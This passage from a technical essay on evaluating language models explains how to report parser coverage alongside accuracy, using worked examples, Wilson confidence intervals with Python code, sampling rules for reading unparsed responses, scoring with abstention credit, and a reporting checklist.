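A fall in Q can also come from false parses. For example, a looser parser might return a number for all 400 unparsed responses, but misread 50 of the 250 missed answers, including 24 that were right, and take an irrelevant wrong number from each of the 150 unfinished calculations. Coverage would then be 100%, but only 96 of the 400 new numbers would be right, so Q and A would both be 57.6%. An evaluator who looked only at these totals might conclude that the model had answered every question and had done badly on the ones the first parser missed. Half of the new numbers were never the model's answers, but the evaluator would have to read a sample of the responses to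 find that out.

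## How to report coverage beside accuracy

Evaluators often publish only a single percentage, so readers can't tell what the coverage was or why some responses went unparsed. Evaluators can fix most of this by publishing a few counts, nearly all of which are already in their logs.

### The counts to publish

A table for the running example could look like this. The truncation counts and the split between missed and absent answers at each difficulty level are new.

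| | All | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Failed in transit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Truncated | 160 | 22 | 138 |
| Parsed | 600 | 420 | 180 |
| Parsed and correct | 480 | 378 | 102 |
| Unparsed | 400 | 80 | 320 |
| Unparsed, answer missed | 250 | 60 | 190 |
| Unparsed, answer absent | 150 | 20 | 130 |

Truncation needs its own row because it overlaps with the others. Ten of the 160 truncated responses contain an answer that the parser could read before being cut off, and the other 150 contain no answer. An evaluator can fill in every row except the last two without reading any unparsed responses.

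A request fails in transit if a service error or lost connection prevents any response. It makes sense to resend such requests and publish how many failed. If more than a few still fail, the evaluator should include them in the worst-case bounds, since requests that need long responses may be more likely to time out.

Yang and Hou (2026), in *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, publish counts of this kind for three Qwen models and two DeepSeek models, all with their reasoning modes off. The models' 1,500 responses to ARC-Challenge all contained a readable answer. Their responses to MATH did not:

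| Models | Token limit | Responses | Truncated, no readable answer | Truncated, answer readable | Finished, no readable answer | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 2,048 | 450 | 49 | 1 | 3 | 88.4% |
| DeepSeek | 2,048 | 300 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 97.7% |
| DeepSeek | 8,192 | 300 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 99.7% |

The same token limit left about 11% of Qwen's responses without a readable answer but under 2% of DeepSeek's. All five of DeepSeek's truncated responses finished under the higher limit, and the scoring software marked three of them right. Reporting only a single accuracy figure for each model would have left out these results.

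The counts should be separate for each model and condition, because a low overall failure rate can hide a high rate for one model or condition. In *SlopBench* (2026), which ranks 18 models by how repetitive their writing is, only 1.15% of outputs are missing, but Muse Spark 1.1 accounts for 140 of the 232 missing outputs. GPT-5.6 Luna is missing 77 of its 270 workplace-chat outputs, or 29%. When the developers rescored the models using only the writing tasks that all 18 had completed, seven models changed places in the middle of the ranking, though none moved outside its published range of plausible ranks.

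The overall rate of unparsed responses can also fall without any model improving. In Temkit's study of how earlier verdicts affect later ones, Qwen3 30B and Claude Opus 4.6 account for about two-thirds of the unparsed responses, with failure rates of 28.4% and 22.3%. A later version of the study added DeepSeek V4 Flash, which had four unparsed responses in 8,190. This lowered the overall rate from 7.85% to 7.09%, although the original models' responses were as hard to parse as before.

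Differences in coverage between conditions matter most when the study is about those conditions. *Framing the Narrative* (2026), which tests whether models adopt the political views of the persona they are talking to, reports the share of usable data for each model at each stage. Most of the missing answers were general overviews of an issue that never gave a rating, and raising the token limit from 15 to 150 did not help. These responses were more common with conservative personas than with liberal ones, so dropping them could create or hide a political difference.

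### The figures and their intervals

The counts give these figures for the running example:

| Figure | Calculation | Value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, C | 600/1,000 | 60% | 56.9–63.0% |
| Conditional accuracy, Q | 480/600 | 80% | 76.6–83.0% |
| Overall accuracy, A | 480/1,000 | 48% | 44.9–51.1% |
| Worst-case bounds on R | 480/1,000 to 880/1,000 | 48–88% | 44.9–89.9% |

The intervals use Wilson's method, which works better than the usual "plus or minus" formula when a share is close to 0% or 100%. For k successes in n responses, with p = k/n and z = 1.96 for a 95% interval, it is:

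(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

In Python:

```python
from math import sqrt

def wilson(k, n, z=1.96):
    p = k / n
    scale = 1 + z**2 / n
    middle = (p + z**2 / (2 * n)) / scale
    half = z * sqrt(p * (1 - p) / n + z**2 / (4 * n**2)) / scale
    return middle - half, middle + half

print(wilson(600, 1000))   # C: 0.569 to 0.630
print(wilson(480, 600))    # Q: 0.766 to 0.830
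print(wilson(480, 1000))   # A: 0.449 to 0.511
```

For the last row of the table, run the function on each bound and keep the outer ends.

The interval for Q runs from 76.6% to 83.0%, well above the full-reading accuracy of 60%. The calculation is correct, but the interval measures only sampling error, not the effect of selection. Inspect Evals' *Best Practices for Evaluations*, a guide for people who write tests for Inspect, similarly warns that standard error bars reflect sampling noise and won't show that a grader model is systematically off.

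Wilson's formula also assumes that the responses are independent, so the interval will be too narrow if the model answers each question several times. Yang and Hou handle this by bootstrapping, where they recalculate the result on thousands of random redraws of the data. They redraw whole questions, so all the responses to a question stay together.

Evaluators who use Q as their headline figure can at least publish the number of parsed outputs. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026) scores only parsed outputs, but lists how many each of its ten models had. Three models had 626, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had 554. If 626 was the full number, readers can count Gemini's missing outputs as failures by multiplying its success rates by 0.885 (554/626).

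*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) goes further and reports two figures for how often a safety judge changes its verdict after a rewrite. One covers only readable verdicts, and the other counts every unreadable verdict as a change. The figures are identical for three of the four judges, which had no unreadable verdicts. For the fourth, Gemini-Flash, 153 of 735 pairs were unreadable. This is a good format, but the two figures don't bound the true rate. The rate over all pairs would be lower than the readable-only figure if none of the unreadable pairs were changes. Both figures also exclude 55 of the 300 test items, which dropped out at an earlier step.

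### Reading a sample of the unparsed responses

The bounds of 48% and 88% are too far apart to be very useful. Reading some of the 400 unparsed responses narrows the range quickly, because the only unknown is q₀, the share of the 400 that contain a correct answer.

Full-reading accuracy is R = A + (1 − C) × q₀, so an error in q₀ affects R by only 1 − C as much. With m responses in the sample, the 95% margin of error on q₀ is at most about 1/√m. To estimate R within a margin E, the evaluator therefore needs to read about

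m = ((1 − C) / E)²

responses. In the running example, a margin of 4 points takes (0.40/0.04)² = 100 responses. A margin of 2 points would take 400 by this formula, which is all of them, but the formula assumes a very large pool. When the pool holds only N unparsed responses, m/(1 + m/N) is enough, which here is 200. With 90% coverage, a 2-point margin takes only 25. At such small numbers the approximation is poor, and it is safer to read at least 50, or all of them if there are fewer.

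Suppose the evaluator reads 100 unparsed responses and finds 30 right answers. The estimate of q₀ is 30%, with a Wilson interval of 21.9% to 39.6%. The estimate of R is then 48% + 0.40 × 30% = 60%, with an interval of 56.8% to 63.8%. This interval applies only to these 1,000 responses. Including the uncertainty from the choice of questions widens it to roughly 56% to 64%, which is about 8 points wide, compared with 40 points before the hour or two of reading.

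The sample of unparsed responses has to be random. The first 100 in the log won't do, because logs often follow the order of the questions, and many benchmarks group questions by subject or difficulty. Before they start, readers need a rule for hedged and contradictory answers. They should not see the model's name, and they should see the answer key only after they have written down the response's final answer, or "none" if it doesn't give one.

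When an evaluation compares models, each model's responses need the same checking. Yang and Hou's scoring software put DeepSeek 7.9 points behind Qwen on MATH. Three grader models then rechecked 70 of the 75 DeepSeek responses that had not been scored as right, but only 24 of Qwen's 77, and DeepSeek came out 6.9 points ahead. Yang and Hou warn that this uneven coverage may have contributed to the reversal. Its effect was probably small, because 49 of Qwen's 53 unchecked responses were truncated with no answer that the parser could read, and the other four could have raised Qwen's score by at most 0.9 points. Some of the 49 might still have contained an answer that the parser missed, but this can't be checked because the study did not keep their full text.

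A sample of the parsed responses is also worth reading for false parses. *When the Ruler is Broken* (2026), a study of models that classify security logs, points out that a script with a faulty parser still runs to completion and reports an accuracy. The only way to detect the fault is to compare the raw outputs with what the parser expected. But a small sample can miss rare errors. If the parser misreads 1% of responses, a reader who checks 100 has a 37% chance of finding no errors.

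### Which figure suits which question

| Question | Figure | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| How often will software that uses this parser get a right answer? | A | 48% |
| How often will a person who reads the response get a right answer? | R | 60% |
| How often is an answer right, if the parser can read it? | Q, with C | 80%, at 60% coverage |
| How often is an answer right, if the model gives one? | R divided by the share of responses with an answer | 600/850 = 70.6% |
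| What could the model do with enough tokens? | R from a new run with a higher limit | unknown |

Which of these accuracy figures matters depends on the reader's purpose. A company that feeds a model's answers straight into a database should care about A, because it can't use an answer its software can't read. A researcher who wants to know whether a model can do the mathematics should care about the last row.

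The third and fourth questions sound almost the same, but their answers differ by nearly 10 points. The fourth question applies to chatbot users, because people can read "one hundred and eighty-six pencils".

### Thresholds fixed in advance

Some researchers set a limit on unparsed responses before a study, so they can't choose one after seeing which models it would exclude.

Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026), in *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, asked 12 models to choose among five invented hotels. If the software couldn't parse a response, it asked again up to two times. They planned to flag any model with more than 5% unparsed responses and report worst-case bounds for it. Only 15 of 61,459 responses were unparsed, and no model came close to the threshold.

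All 15 failures came from a small model, phi3:mini, in a side experiment that asked for the top three hotels instead of one. They made up 5.1% of its 297 responses in that experiment. The threshold had no effect because it applied to each model's overall failure rate, which was only 0.26% for phi3:mini. The main results are unaffected because they don't use the side experiment. But Baig and colleagues also justify ignoring the failures by saying there were too few to relate to any model or task, and 15 failures by one model on one task are clearly not random.

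Marks and Vollberg used a looser threshold in their study of how models rate wins and losses. They ran each model as a series of simulated participants and required the software to parse at least 80% of each participant's expected answers. Every participant passed, including those with the misread Grok 4.3 ratings described earlier, because a misread rating counts as parsed.

A threshold does limit how far Q can overstate accuracy. For a model with a Q of 80%, the limit is 4 points at 95% coverage and 16 points at 80% coverage. Four points may be acceptable for a single score but is too much for a comparison between two close competitors. A better test for comparisons uses the size of the lead. If model 1 leads model 2 in overall accuracy, the lead is certain to survive a full reading when

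A₁ − A₂ > 1 − C₂

because model 2 can gain at most its own unparsed share, and model 1 can't fall below A₁. A 3-point lead is therefore safe if the trailing model has 98% coverage, but not if it has 95%.

Strict thresholds can also leave little to report. Adeyemi and colleagues withhold accuracy gains when baseline coverage is below 95%, which was the case for 45 of their 80 combinations of model, dataset and condition. It seems best to use a threshold as Baig and colleagues planned to, to trigger more work. For example, someone could have to read a sample when coverage is below 95%, and the table would still show coverage when it is above 95%.

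### The curve of accuracy against coverage

High accuracy on a limited share of questions can be a reasonable goal. A medical model that answers 60% of questions and refers the rest to a doctor may be more useful than one that answers everything. Selective prediction is the study of models that can decline to answer, and its standard tool is a curve of accuracy against coverage. Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener analyzed this trade-off in 2010. They measured the error rate on answered questions, which they called risk, instead of accuracy.

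To draw the curve, the evaluator needs a confidence score for every answer. They sort the answers from most to least confident, keep those above a cutoff, and calculate accuracy on the ones they kept. Each cutoff gives one point. Suppose the evaluator in the running example has recovered all 850 answers, of which 600 are right, and has a confidence score for each:

| Answers kept | Coverage | Right | Accuracy on those kept |
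|---|---|---|---|
| 200 most confident | 20% | 194 | 97.0% |
| 400 most confident | 40% | 370 | 92.5% |
| 600 most confident | 60% | 510 | 85.0% |
| All 850 | 85% | 600 | 70.6% |
| The 600 that the original parser read | 60% | 480 | 80.0% |

The original parser also kept 600 answers, but it chose them by format. The accuracy of those answers is 80%, which is higher than the 70.6% we would expect from 600 answers chosen at random, because the model tended to use the right format on easier questions. It is lower than the 85% from choosing by confidence.

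More importantly, nobody chose the parser's trade-off between coverage and accuracy. An operator who wants 90% accuracy can raise a confidence cutoff until the model reaches it, but a parser has no equivalent setting. The model also attempted the other 400 questions, and a user would have seen 250 of those answers, more than half of them wrong. It would therefore be misleading to report "80% accuracy at 60% coverage" as if the model had withheld answers that were likely to be wrong.

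Single accuracy-coverage points are also hard to compare. If one model has 80% accuracy at 60% coverage and another has 75% accuracy at 80% coverage, either could be more accurate at the same coverage. With confidence scores, the evaluator can drop the second model's least confident answers until it also covers 60%, and then compare the two accuracies.

### Separating "not attempted" from "wrong"

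Some benchmarks give a model credit for declining to answer. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. A grader model marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. "I don't know" counts as not attempted, while a hedged reply that names two people counts as incorrect if it contradicts the answer key. The researchers read 300 graded responses and disagreed with the grader on two.

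"Measuring short-form factuality in large language models" reports the share of all questions answered correctly, which corresponds to A, and the share of attempted questions answered correctly, which corresponds to Q. The two can rank models differently. GPT-4o was right on 38.2% of all questions and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 28.9%. But Claude declined 35.0% of the questions and was right on 44.5% of those it attempted, compared with under 39% for GPT-4o, which attempted nearly all of them.

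The paper combines the two shares into an F-score, their harmonic mean. With c correct answers, a attempts and n questions, this simplifies to F = 2c/(n + a). One more attempt adds 1 to the denominator and, on average, twice its chance of being right to the numerator, so it raises the score when that chance is above F/2. A model with an F-score of 35%, like Claude 3.5 Sonnet, would gain by guessing whenever it was more than 17.5% sure. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the F-score can reward guessing.

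Wei and colleagues' alternative gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for no attempt and −p for an incorrect answer. Guessing then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above p/(1 + p), which is 50% for p = 1 and 90% for p = 9. With p = 1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores −7.2 points per 100 questions and GPT-4o scores −22.6, although GPT-4o has the higher overall accuracy. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a later test of factual knowledge, also uses an index that scores a wrong guess lower than declining to answer. The choice of p is somewhat arbitrary, as Wei and colleagues say, but it requires the evaluator to state how bad a wrong answer is.

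Scores like these make parsing failures more dangerous, because an unparsed response can easily be counted as "not attempted". In the running example, the parsed responses contain 480 right and 120 wrong answers. With p = 9 and the unparsed responses scored as 0, the model gets 480 − 9 × 120 = −600 points, or −0.60 per question. A careful reader would find 120 more right answers and 130 more wrong ones in the unparsed responses, for a total of 600 − 9 × 250 = −1,650 points, or −1.65 per question. The first score is higher because it leaves out the penalty for the 130 wrong answers the parser couldn't read.

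Even a grader that reads the whole text can group truncated responses with refusals. Under SimpleQA's definitions, a response that breaks off before giving an answer is "not attempted", although the model never declined to answer. A fair report needs to list explicit refusals separately from truncated and misformatted responses.

### Official guidance

The closest thing to international guidance is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) by NAAIMES, a network of government AI bodies from nine countries and the European Union. It advises evaluators to read transcripts, particularly of failed runs, because totals may not reveal formatting errors, misunderstood instructions or subtle refusals. It also advises them to sort these failures into categories, keep full logs, check automated scoring against human judgment on a representative sample, and report uncertainty. It recommends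 starting with a small trial run, which would expose a parser that fails on 40% of responses before the evaluator has paid for the full run.

This guidance is sound, but it has no rule on whether an unreadable answer stays in the denominator and no recommendation that evaluators publish coverage. An evaluator could follow it carefully and still report 80% for the running example. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a US draft on the same subject in January 2026, with a section on analyzing and reporting results. The draft is voluntary, and NAAIMES builds on it.

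The most specific official rule is in Inspect, where UK AISI counts a tested model's unreadable answer as wrong. But Inspect's summary doesn't show coverage. Its "scored" count includes answers that failed only because of their format, so the running example would show 1,000 scored responses, none unscored, and 48% accuracy. The evaluator has to count the reason codes that Inspect attaches to each score to find the 60% coverage.

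Inspect Evals advises recording why each run ended and suggests reporting results by difficulty. To check a grader model, it recommends starting with 50 to 100 human labels, close to the sample of 100 in the running example, and collecting more if the intervals are too wide.

### A checklist

1. Save the full text of every response, the reason it ended and its token count.
2. Try the parser on a small run and read everything it rejects.
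3. Decide how to score unparsed responses, and what coverage will trigger extra checks, before looking at any accuracy figures.
4. Publish the counts for each model, condition and level of difficulty.
5. Report C, Q and A with their denominators and intervals, and the worst-case bounds.
6. Read a random sample of unparsed responses to estimate q₀ and R, with the same effort for every model.
7. Read some parsed responses to look for false parses.
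8. List explicit refusals separately from truncated and misformatted responses.
9. Before claiming that one model beats another, check that its lead in A is larger than the other model's unparsed share, or use the estimates of R.
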